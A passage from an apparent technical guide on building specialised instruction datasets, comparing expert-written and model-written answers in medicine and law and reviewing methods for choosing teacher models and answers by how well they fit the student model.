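Two independent readers will find more errors than one. If each caught a third of the errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 56%. The real figure will be lower, since an error that is hard for one expert to spot is often hard for the next. Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues gave two radiologists 200 real reports in which a model had flagged mistakes. Both confirmed the mistake in 99 reports, and at least one did so in 163. The share of flagged reports with a confirmed mistake is therefore about 50% if both experts must agree and 82% if one is enough. The builder should choose between these rules before the experts start reading.

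## How expert-written and model-revised answers differ

An instruction dataset can contain answers that an expert wrote unaided, model drafts that an expert revised, existing answers that a model rewrote, and answers that a model wrote alone. Doctors, lawyers or a model judge can rate which kind is better to read, or a builder can train the same student model on each kind and see which version performs best. These comparisons can give different results. For example, an expert's three-word reply may be all that a colleague needs but teach a student model almost nothing.

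### Physicians against models on HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test based on conversations that doctors wrote about consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians also answered the questions themselves, with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

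| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians adds features to GPT-5.4, including medical literature search. It scored 10.9 points higher than plain GPT-5.4, which scored only 4.4 points higher than the physicians. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the 10.9-point gap comes from the clinical product and how much from the design of the test. If the search function explains most of the gap, someone building a dataset would gain more from giving the teacher model good sources than from switching to a slightly better model.

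OpenAI built the test and also offers the product that ranked first. The model that marks the answers is again GPT-5.4, according to Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *InclusionMed*, who reran the test in November with the official scoring rules. Other features make the test harder for the models. About a third of the conversations come from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

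The judge checks each answer against a detailed list of criteria, which favours thorough answers. Suppose the list for the urinary infection question awards two points each for the drug, the length of treatment, when to reassess, the signs of a kidney infection and the common side effects, and deducts three points for a wrong dose. A doctor's two-sentence answer that covers the first three items scores 6 out of 10, while a model's answer that covers all five but gives a wrong dose scores 7. A builder should prefer the doctor's answer, because a student model trained on the other one learns the wrong dose. The official scoring includes an adjustment for length, which should reduce the reward for padding, but the doctor still loses points for omissions. The overall scores don't show how much of the physicians' shortfall came from omissions and how much from errors.

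Models have improved since April. In the November rerun, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61 in each of the five types of clinical work, from diagnosis to follow-up, without being built into a clinical product.

The first HealthBench, from 2025, also tested expert revision. Doctors improved the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, and doctors who wrote unaided scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The eye surgeons' ratings of each other's answers showed the same advantage for edited drafts. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers. As teacher models improve, expert revision probably improves the general quality of answers less, leaving experts the harder job of finding the few remaining errors.

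### What readers take for quality

Professional writers judge text more strictly than models do. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that models had drafted and professional writers had edited. Common faults in such drafts include clichés, overblown description and unnecessary explanation. The team trained one model to imitate the edits and another to score the results. When nine experienced writers ranked the texts, their rankings matched the scoring model's 66% of the time, rising to 72.2% when its scores for two versions of a text differed by more than a point.

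On 4,729 comparisons of writing, most of them decided by experts, the scoring model trained on the writers' edits reached 74%, while leading general-purpose models of the time scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. The general-purpose models did especially badly when a person had written one text and a model the other. In one example, a model rated a machine-written passage above one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022.

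Much of the evidence that model-revised answers are better, including CoachLM's largest gains, comes from model judges. That is a reason for caution, even though newer models may be better judges and style matters less in a dosing instruction than in a short story.

Presentation can also mislead doctors. In *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models wrote patient records from medical reference knowledge, without using real records as seeds. Four physicians then read real and synthetic records and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They attributed 75.0% of the real records and 60.7% of the synthetic ones to people. If the 112 guesses were split evenly between real and synthetic records, the difference is eight guesses and could be due to chance.

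According to Lai and colleagues, the physicians tended to assume that people had written the complete, orderly records and that a machine had generated those with gaps and chaotic formatting. But real records often have missing fields and muddled logic, and the physicians rated the synthetic records as more complete than the real ones. In an audit, the same assumption could lead an expert to trust a tidy answer more than its content justifies.

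The project also measured variety with self-BLEU, a score that compares the wording of each record with the others in its collection. A higher score means more repetition. Records from a Chinese medical database scored 42, synthetic records between 52 and 58, and notes from an American hospital database 86. The collections contain different kinds of records, so the scores are only a rough guide, but they show that human text is not always more varied than synthetic text. Hospital notes probably score so high because they reuse stock phrases. GPT-5's records were less repetitive when a program first chose each patient's age, habits and circumstances, scoring 52 compared with 59 when GPT-5 wrote them directly.

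### Why familiar wording helps a student

A model-written answer can be better for training than a human-written one, even when both are correct. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu took five public datasets of human-written reasoning, two on maths problems, two on programming tasks and one on common-sense questions. They kept the questions, had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new answers, and trained two student models on each version.

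| Task and student | Starting model | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| School maths, Llama 2 (13 billion) | 35.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Algebra, Mistral | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Algebra, Llama 2 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| Common sense, Mistral | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
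| Common sense, Llama 2 | 59.7% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 67.8% |

Training on GPT-4's answers produced better results than training on human ones in all ten combinations of dataset and student model, though Llama 2 gained only 0.2 points on one set of programming tasks. Training on human answers could also damage related skills. Mistral's school maths score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on human algebra answers, but rose to 55.3% after training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions.

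Ren and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Before any training, both students assigned a higher probability to the models' wording than to the human wording. The usual measure is perplexity, which falls as that probability rises. When the style of an answer is already familiar, more of the student's training can presumably go towards the reasoning and less towards imitating the style.

Extra detail cannot account for most of the gain from GPT-4's answers, although its algebra answers averaged 329 tokens, about twice the length of the human ones. When the researchers had GPT-4 write still longer, step-by-step answers, Mistral's algebra score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. When GPT-4 added steps to the human answers while keeping their style, the score was 22.3%, only slightly above the 20.6% from the original human answers.

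The researchers also varied the wording while trying to keep the content the same. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the versions by familiarity, measured as the probability the student model assigned to them. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more familiar versions and 23.1% after training on the less familiar ones. For Llama 2, the difference was 2.2 points. This is the most direct evidence that familiar wording helps, though an unusual paraphrase may also be less clear.

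A third test used no stronger model. Mistral rewrote the human answers in its own style, and a program discarded rewrites with a wrong final answer. More than a quarter of the school maths rewrites were discarded, but training on the rest raised Mistral's score to 51.0%, compared with 43.4% for training on the human originals. In algebra, only 24% of the rewrites passed. When Mistral was trained on those 240 questions, it scored 19.6% with the rewrites and 17.4% with the human originals.

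Finally, the student models drafted answers and GPT-4 corrected them with as few changes as possible. Trained on these corrected answers, Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra and 56.2% on school maths, close to its results with GPT-4's own answers, even though GPT-4 had missed some of the errors. An expert who corrects the student's own drafts might get the same benefit. But the experiment with hospital summaries, in which GPT-5.5 edited drafts by small models, showed that any additions must be based on information available to the student.

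Familiar wording cannot make up for bad reasoning. Mistral scored 58.6% after training on its own answers to common-sense questions, compared with 68.0% after training on human answers. A program had accepted Mistral's answers because they ended in the right option, but many of them contained unsound reasoning.

The finding also applies to fewer cases than its wide use suggests. The student models already had most of the facts they needed for school maths, but a specialised dataset has to teach facts that the student lacks. A student will assign a low probability to a sentence about an unfamiliar drug, however it is phrased. The conflicting results of Li's and Nguyen's teams on rewritten answers suggest the same limit. A builder should therefore remove unfamiliar wording but keep unfamiliar content. Perplexity alone cannot distinguish the two, so a filter that keeps only the most familiar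 answers would delete many of the expert's most useful contributions. The next section covers more precise measures of how well a teacher's answers fit a student.

### Comparisons in medicine and law

*SAGE* (October 2026) describes a method for generating medical questions and answers from source material. A student model trained on its output did substantially better than the same model trained on the original, human-compiled training sets of three well-known medical tests. *SAGE* suggests this is partly because those sets were not primarily designed for instruction training. MedQA, for example, supplies the correct option but no explanation. The experiment therefore compares full model-written answers with exam keys, and offers little evidence about how well the student would have done if trained on physicians' full answers.

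The Meditron experiment fits this explanation. Removing the public exam questions hurt the student model most, and the teacher model had added its reasoning to those questions. Human-written questions and answer keys seem well worth having, as long as they come with explanations the student can learn from.

Lai and colleagues compared real and synthetic patient records more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on each kind and tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and a broader exam (MMLU).

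| Training data | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.0% | 69.5% |
| Real records | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Synthetic records | 85.0% | 83.0% |

Every score is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 questions per test. If so, the two versions' scores differ by three questions on one test and five on the other, in opposite directions. Most of the gain evidently did not depend on whether the patients were real. However, exam questions are as tidy as synthetic records, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a student trained on idealised records would handle messy real ones.

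For *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had models generate question-and-answer pairs directly from German statutes. Student models trained on the pairs clearly outperformed their starting models on German legal questions. Bashir and colleagues conclude that such data are a robust alternative to manual annotation. This gain shows that the pairs were useful, but showing that they can replace lawyers' answers would require training a student on those answers too.

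In the Korean legal experiment by Kim and colleagues, training on 980 expert-written pairs gave better results than training on the 19,000 pairs that GPT-4 had generated from them by Self-Instruct.

Comparisons of large general datasets can't settle this debate because the datasets mix human and model text too thoroughly. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared two of the largest open ones, Tulu 3's mixture and SmolTalk. Tulu's 940,000 pairs come from existing collections, including real users' requests, and from prompts generated by GPT-4o to fill the gaps. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million pairs and puts more weight on long conversations generated by models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama's average score on 14 tests rose from 41.7 to 50.3 with Tulu and to 51.4 with SmolTalk. Tulu gave better results on programming, and a student model with 1.7 billion parameters scored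 almost the same with either dataset.

Djuhera and colleagues then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama rate the quality of every pair. They sampled about 100,000 pairs from each dataset and kept the 80,000 or so with the best ratings across both samples. The Llama student trained on this selection did better overall than one trained on the Tulu sample but worse than one trained on the SmolTalk sample, and it did badly on programming. Choosing pairs by quality alone had apparently upset the balance of tasks. Training on a revised selection that also took the type of task into account matched or beat training on either full dataset on key tests, with 14% fewer pairs than Tulu.

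None of these projects trained the same student model on two sets of long answers to the same questions, one written by doctors or lawyers and the other by a model. That would be the fairest test of expert prose, and a few hundred questions would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Mistral's school maths scores.

### What expert text adds

Med-PaLM, Google's medical model, is the classic case for using a few excellent expert answers. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had five clinicians from the US and UK write exemplary answers to health questions that members of the public ask. The clinicians removed unsuitable question-answer pairs, leaving 65. The team used these to adapt Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters. They kept its weights unchanged and trained only a short string of numbers that goes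 before every prompt.

Other clinicians then rated answers to 140 new questions without knowing who had written them, and laypeople rated how helpful they were.

| Share of answers | Clinicians | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 92.9% | 61.9% | 92.6% |
| Important information missing | 11.1% | 47.6% | 15.3% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 1.4% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
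| Could lead to harm | 5.7% | 29.7% | 5.9% |
| Helpful, according to laypeople | 91.1% | 60.6% | 80.3% |

Training on sixty-five examples made the model's answers much fuller and safer but did not reduce its errors. The apparent increase in incorrect content amounts to about four answers, too few to mean much. Singhal and colleagues suggest that longer answers leave out less but create more chances for error. A small set of expert answers evidently works well for showing a model how to answer, but it contains far too little medical information to correct the model's factual errors.

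These clinicians, who knew they were writing reference answers, also gave far more complete answers than the eye surgeons' brief replies would suggest. The length of experts' answers depends partly on what the builder asks for, and a request for "a short reply to a patient" will produce poor material for a dataset that needs explanations.

*HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (2023) describes another early project, which tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of text by training a model on a mixture of doctors' real answers and ChatGPT's. The doctors' answers were meant to supply medical knowledge and show the model how to diagnose and prescribe, while ChatGPT's were meant to teach it to follow instructions and talk fluently. The team then trained it with rewards from another model that scored answers for correctness, richness, logic and diagnostic ability. It beat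 the ChatGPT of the time in over 60% of longer conversations. That result comes from the whole training process, so it can't show what each source contributed, but using the two sources for different purposes still makes sense.

Experts can also say that nobody knows the answer, but the usual way of collecting their answers tends to exclude such responses. The clinicians who wrote examples for Med-PaLM generally dropped a question when they felt they could not write an ideal answer, for instance because the necessary information was not known. This kept flawed answers out of the dataset, but it also removed examples that would have shown the model how to admit ignorance. It would be better to keep such questions and have the expert write what is known, what isn't, and what the patient should do in the meantime.

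Models are still relatively weak at gathering missing information and clarifying the request. In the November rerun of HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models did worst on this out of eight kinds of criteria. The median model met 66% of these criteria, against 72% for medical accuracy. Models add many cautious phrases, as the eye surgeons complained, but this is a different skill from finding out what information is missing.

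The teacher model can at least help find doubtful questions. Singhal and colleagues had Flan-PaLM answer each exam question 41 times and withheld its answer when the responses varied too much. With 45% of the questions withheld, accuracy on the rest rose to as much as 82.5%, compared with 67.6% when the model answered every question. An expert who reads the withheld questions can tell whether the model is missing established knowledge or the profession has no answer either.

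Tests measure knowledge of local practice less than any other quality. *InclusionMed* identified the country for 338 tasks in its collection of five medical benchmarks, and 318 of them were set in the United States. Only 27 of 2,331 scoring criteria concerned adapting to the patient's context or the available resources. Models did well on such criteria in HealthBench Professional, but good scores on so few cases, most of them American, are weak evidence of how models would do in a clinic in Senegal. Experts have the advantage only for places where they have worked, so the builder needs at least one reviewer from wherever the student model will be used.

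### The four kinds of answer compared

For most specialised datasets, the evidence supports having an expert decide what the answer must say, a capable model write it, and an expert recheck the claims. In the table, (M) marks entries based on a measurement, usually from a single study in one field. Unmarked entries are judgements.

| Property | Expert-written | Expert-revised | Model-revised | Model-written |
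|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Very few errors in clinicians' reference answers (M) | Rated above surgeons' unaided answers (M), but physicians miss many planted errors (M) | Depends on the reviser; a weak one spoiled correct code (M) | Depends on the teacher; 58% to 95% valid in small audits (M) |
| Completeness | High in reference answers (M), low in quick replies (M) | Higher than surgeons' unaided answers (M) | Usually higher than the original | High on physicians' scoring lists (M) |
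| Length | 90 characters on average from eye surgeons (M) | Surgeons cut drafts by a quarter (M); language experts mostly expanded them (M) | Three times the original in Alpaca (M) | Twice the human length in algebra (M) |
| Style | Varies between writers | Fewer clichés if the reviser writes well | Uniform | Uniform, with clichés that model judges overlook |
| Variety | High or low, depending on the source (M) | Follows the drafts | Wording moves towards the reviser's | Between two sets of real patient records (M) |
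| Local practice | Good for places the expert knows | Good if the reviser looks for it | Limited to what the original and the reviser contain | Hardly tested outside the United States |
| Admitting that something is unknown | Good, if the builder keeps such questions | Good, if the reviser adds it | Adds caution when asked to check claims (M) | Relatively weak at asking for missing information (M) |
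| Effect on the student | Small gains in maths (M); 980 legal pairs beat 19,000 model-written ones (M) | Modest gain in Alpaca (M) | Beats human originals if the reviser is capable (M) | Beats human answers in reasoning tasks (M); may lack specialised facts |

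## Why the strongest model is not always the best teacher

Experiments since 2024 have found that when a teacher model writes the training answers, one with higher test scores often produces no better a student than a lower-scoring teacher, and sometimes a worse one, even though it should make fewer mistakes. Several groups have therefore proposed choosing teachers, or individual answers, by how well they fit the student. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and general chat, and the clearest comparison in medicine favoured the stronger teacher.

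### The Larger Models' Paradox

For *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues had 19 models from six families answer the same 100,000 general instructions. They trained five student models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers, and later an 8-billion-parameter Llama on some of the sets. A GPT model then compared the students' replies with those of older GPT-4 versions on two collections of user requests. The table shows the average share of comparisons that two of the students won, with the results for one collection adjusted for reply length.

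| Teacher | Llama student, 3 billion parameters | Llama student, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 10.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 9.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 5.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 7.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 10.4% | 30.3% |

Xu and colleagues use the term "Larger Models' Paradox" for the observation that a larger model does not always write better training answers than a smaller one in the same family. Their evidence is weaker than the name suggests. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter student on four different samples of the instructions, its average score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, so a 0.2-point gap between two Llama teachers is too small to be meaningful. The largest Qwen model was also the best teacher for the 8-billion-parameter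 student by a wide margin. Size is a poor guide to how well a model teaches, but this does not mean that smaller models are better teachers.

The judge's bias towards certain writing styles may also have affected the ranking. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter student, GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers, at 5.7% against 16.2% for the largest Qwen model. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter than those the judge tends to score highly. If so, the experiment partly measured how closely each teacher's style matched the judge's bias.

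Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, avoided this problem by using maths questions with known answers. They trained Qwen students of three sizes on answers from nine teachers, using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. More accurate teachers still did not consistently produce more accurate students. This result is better evidence for the paradox because neither wrong answers nor a judge's preferences can explain it.

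The pattern also appears, though not always, when students learn from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In one comparison in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student did worst with the largest of three Qwen3 teachers at every setting, though each result comes from a single run. By contrast, *ForkLeft* (2026), which trains a different type of language model, reports that every increase in teacher strength raised the student's gain.

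### Adjusting quality for fit

Xu and colleagues compare a large teacher's answers to a college textbook in the hands of a primary school pupil. To predict which teacher will suit a student without training it on every dataset, they propose the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward:

$$\mathrm{CAR}(D,\theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta\, L(D,\theta)}$$

*D* is the set of answers from one teacher, and *θ* stands for the student's parameters before training. *r*(*D*) is the average score the answers get from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. *L*(*D*, *θ*) is the student's average loss on the answers, which is high when they are unfamiliar. *β*, which the team set to 3, controls how much unfamiliarity counts.

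Across the five students, the formula's ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with the ranking based on the trained students' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The reward model's marks alone reached 0.871, and the student's perplexity alone only 0.432. Most of the predictive power therefore came from answer quality, and fit added very little. With a weaker reward model, adjusting for fit slightly lowered the average correlation, from 0.804 to 0.798.

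### Keeping the answer the student finds most probable

A builder can also collect several answers to each question and choose among them. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced GRAPE, which keeps the answer with the highest probability under the starting model. For an answer *y* of *m* tokens to an instruction *x*, the score is usually averaged per token:

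$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

The log-probabilities are negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on about 80,800 problems in coding, mathematics and logic, using answers from six models and filtering out wrong results. All four students did better with GRAPE's selection than with answers from only the strongest teacher, a 405-billion-parameter Llama. The gains ranged from 2.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 13.8 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

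*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), a later paper by another team, found a much smaller benefit from GRAPE. It compared GRAPE with choosing the answer to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, a method that requires no scoring by the student. GRAPE was ahead by a little over one point in maths and about level in coding.

Training text can also be too familiar to the student. Zhang and colleagues trained students on solutions written by an already trained copy of the same model, which should be as familiar as text can get. These students did worse than those trained on the original dataset, with the Llama student averaging 29.4 instead of 36.8. The researchers attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the solutions.

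### Scoring one reasoning step at a time

Just, Ko and Jia (2025) report in *The Signal Is in the Steps* that GRAPE's score becomes unreliable for long reasoning from several teachers. They collected correct solutions to 817 maths problems from three reasoning models. The student models assigned the highest probability to Qwen3-32B's solutions, but learned the least from them and the most from QwQ-32B's.

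Just and colleagues found two causes. Long solutions are full of predictable filler such as "Okay" and "So", which raises the average probability without teaching the student anything. Repetition has the same effect. In one solution, the student gave the last digit of the result 177 a probability of 16% at the first mention and 99.99% at the third, because by then it only had to copy the number.

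Their remedy is to divide a solution into *p* steps and score each one with only the question and the *k* preceding steps in view:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\log P_\theta\left(s_{i,t} \mid x,\, s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1},\, s_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the *i*-th step and |*s*ᵢ| is its number of tokens. Each step counts equally regardless of length, and a late step gains less from repeating an early one. The table gives the average accuracy on seven maths tests after training on one solution per problem.

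| Rule for choosing the solution | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Random choice | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Most probable as a whole (GRAPE's rule) | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Most probable step by step | 44.0% | 72.6% |

For the larger student, step-by-step selection also beat training on QwQ-32B's solutions alone, which gave 71.9%, but the 0.7-point lead is too small to justify running three teachers. More usefully, step scores on just 200 problems ranked the three teachers correctly, so a builder could find the best one and use only that. The method has a serious weakness for medicine because later steps that follow from a wrong early step can still score well.

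### Estimating how much the student would have to change

Hu and colleagues go a step further in Student-Centric Answer Sampling. They estimate how large a change to the student's weights each correct answer would cause, and prefer answers that need a small one. Computing that change exactly for every candidate is expensive, so they use an approximate cost:

$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A\, d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

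*d*_A and *d*_Q are the student's average loss per token on the answer and on the question. *μ*_A and *μ*_Q are the averages of the student's internal vectors for the answer's tokens and the question's tokens, after scaling each vector to length 1. The first term grows when the answer is unfamiliar and its tokens have similar vectors. The second also depends on how closely the answer's vectors resemble the question's, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

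The method scores the answers to each question, where lower is better, and picks one at random from the lowest-scoring fifth. It trains the student on the chosen answers and then scores the answers again. Always picking the lowest-scoring answer worked less well, probably because the scores are noisy estimates.

Hu and colleagues tested the method with 30 teachers, six students and six tasks. With it, three Qwen students scored on average 3.2 to 3.5 points higher than with the best of seven rival methods. Only the four maths tasks used all 30 teachers. For the two general tasks, a single Llama model wrote ten answers to each instruction. The main results compare the methods with one another but not with the untrained students, so they don't show how much the students improved.

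The comparison did not include GRAPE itself. It included a plain perplexity rule that did very badly, but that rule ranked answers in nearly the opposite order to the exact calculation. It was probably keeping the least familiar answers, so its result does not test GRAPE. A version of the formula that used only the student's loss is closer to GRAPE, and it did worse than the full formula in maths for both students tested.

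### Choosing a teacher by how it restates a question

All three selection methods need a stock of finished answers, which is expensive when each one runs to thousands of words. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a much cheaper test. They ask each candidate teacher to explain in its own words what a problem is asking, and measure the student's loss on the first 100 tokens. For teacher *i*, the rephrasing loss is the average over the sampled problems *j*:

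$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\mathcal{L}^{100}\left(x_j,\, y_{ij}^{\mathrm{rephr}},\, \theta_0\right)\right]$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the problem, *y* is the teacher's restatement, and *θ*₀ is the untrained student. The builder picks the teacher with the lowest value. To test this rule, Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on each teacher's solutions to the same 1,000 maths problems.

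| Teacher | Student's average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 43.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 37.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% |

Jin and colleagues report that students did worse as the teacher's rephrasing loss rose. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the pairs for Fully Open Meditron, was the least effective of the six teachers here, but this result is not evidence about the quality of its medical answers. The differences are very large, and fit may not explain all of them. Jin and colleagues describe no filter for wrong solutions in this test and cut solutions off at 16,384 tokens, so some teachers may have supplied more wrong or unfinished solutions than others.

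QwQ-32B also came first in the experiment by Just and colleagues. Both teams used Qwen2.5 students, and QwQ-32B is built on Qwen2.5. Students in Xu's experiment also tended to do better with teachers from their own family. A builder should therefore first try a teacher closely related to the student. The result for Qwen3.6-27B shows that coming from the same developer is not enough.

### Two correct answers to one question

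The rules can disagree, as an invented example shows. The patient is again the woman with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection and an eGFR of 30, who should get fosfomycin.

- Answer A: "The patient is a woman with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection and an eGFR of 30. Let me think about which antibiotic would suit her. Fosfomycin."
- Answer B: "Nitrofurantoin needs an eGFR of at least 45, and hers is 30. Fosfomycin is suitable at that level, so prescribe fosfomycin."

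Suppose the student gives the sentences these probabilities:

| Sentence | Tokens | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| A1, restates the case | 20 | −0.3 |
| A2, announces some thinking | 16 | −0.4 |
| A3, names the drug | 4 | −2.5 |
| B1, gives the limit for nitrofurantoin | 18 | −1.0 |
| B2, draws the conclusion | 12 | −0.8 |

Averaged over all its tokens, answer A scores (−6.0 − 6.4 − 10.0)/40, or −0.56, and answer B scores (−18.0 − 9.6)/30, or −0.92. If each sentence counts as a step and the shorter context leaves the values unchanged, local step scoring gives A (−0.3 − 0.4 − 2.5)/3, or −1.07, and B −0.90.

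The other two rules need more assumptions. For Hu's cost, I assume that *λ* is 0.5, the loss on the question is 1.5, and the two vector terms are 0.5 and 0.4 for both answers. The Compatibility-Adjusted Reward applies to whole datasets, so I assume one teacher that always writes like A and another that always writes like B, with reward model scores of 6 and 9 respectively.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
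|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE (higher is better) | −0.56 | −0.92 | A |
| Local step scoring (higher is better) | −1.07 | −0.90 | B |
| Student-Centric Answer Sampling (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.49 | A |
| Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (higher is better) | 2.24 | 2.39 | B |

Rephrasing loss does not use the answers at all. It would favour the teacher that restates the question in more familiar words.

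Under two of the rules, answer A scores higher even though it omits the kidney limit, which is what a student most needs to learn here. B wins only narrowly under the other two. Adding one more filler sentence, scored at −0.3, to A would raise its step score to −0.88, above B's. If the reward model gave B an 8 instead of a 9, B's adjusted reward would fall to 2.13, below A's.

### What makes an answer hard to learn from

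Unfamiliar wording is the explanation with the best evidence, chiefly the paraphrasing experiment by Ren and colleagues. Jin's result also supports it, because a restated question contains no solution and differs between teachers mainly in wording. However, Jin's result comes from only six teachers and one student, and a correlation cannot show that the wording caused the difference.

One plausible problem is that a very capable model may skip steps that a small one has to work out. Just and colleagues found that single steps in test solutions closely resembled steps in the training data (a similarity of 0.94 out of 1), while whole solutions were less similar (0.76). They conclude that students learn steps and recombine them. If so, a missing step would leave a gap. But short texts tend to resemble each other more than long ones do, and the comparison does not show that stronger teachers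 skip more steps. Adding steps to answers also did not help much in Ren's experiments.

An answer can also assume knowledge the student lacks, as Xu's textbook comparison suggests. The invented facts in Becker's experiment fit this explanation. None of these studies varied the assumed knowledge while keeping the answer's wording and steps the same, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### From mathematics to medicine and law

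The selection rules come almost entirely from work on maths, coding and general requests. Just and colleagues also tested their maths-trained students on science questions. Jin's team used its rephrasing rule to pick a teacher model for medicine but did not train student models on the medical alternatives. None of the five teams tested its rule on legal questions.

The difference matters because small models have already learned a lot of mathematics. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the average probability that starting models gave to the tokens of training answers. It was about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in a kind of puzzle new to the models. They then changed the training loss so that improbable tokens counted less. Compared with the ordinary loss, this greatly improved results in mathematics, made almost no difference in medicine and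 gave worse results on the puzzles.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reported less consistent results in medicine. Giving more weight to tokens to which the student already assigned high probability raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's average on ten medical tests from 33.0 to 36.5, but lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama's from 47.4 to 38.6. Both studies changed how the student learns from an answer rather than which answer it is trained on, so they are indirect evidence. Still, they give little reason to expect the large gains from familiarity in maths to recur in medicine.

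*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026), from the company Tether, reports the most direct medical test. The team trained the same 4-billion-parameter student on answers to the same 170,000 prompts, changing only the teacher. The stronger teacher was Baichuan-M3, with 235 billion parameters. It averaged 74.8 on seven sets of exam-style questions and scored 77 on the medical conversations in HealthBench, compared with 72.6 and 67 for the 32-billion-parameter Fleming-R1.

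| Source of the answers | Student's exam average | Student's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming-R1 | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| Both, mixed | 63.4 | 60.0 |

The stronger teacher, Baichuan-M3, produced a student that did much better on open-ended questions, but it made no difference to exam scores. The team built its final 4-billion-parameter version from a model that initially scored 63.1 in the exams and 63 on HealthBench. If that model was also the student here, neither teacher improved its exam scores, and Fleming-R1 slightly lowered its HealthBench score. A model graded the HealthBench answers, so part of Baichuan-M3's advantage may come from its writing style.

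Mixing the two teachers gave almost the same result as using the weaker one alone. Vitabile and colleagues think the mixture was less coherent. In the maths experiments, researchers also mixed teachers, but they chose each answer for its fit. Until someone tries this selection method in medicine, a single good teacher is the safer choice.

### When the familiar answer leaves out the lesson

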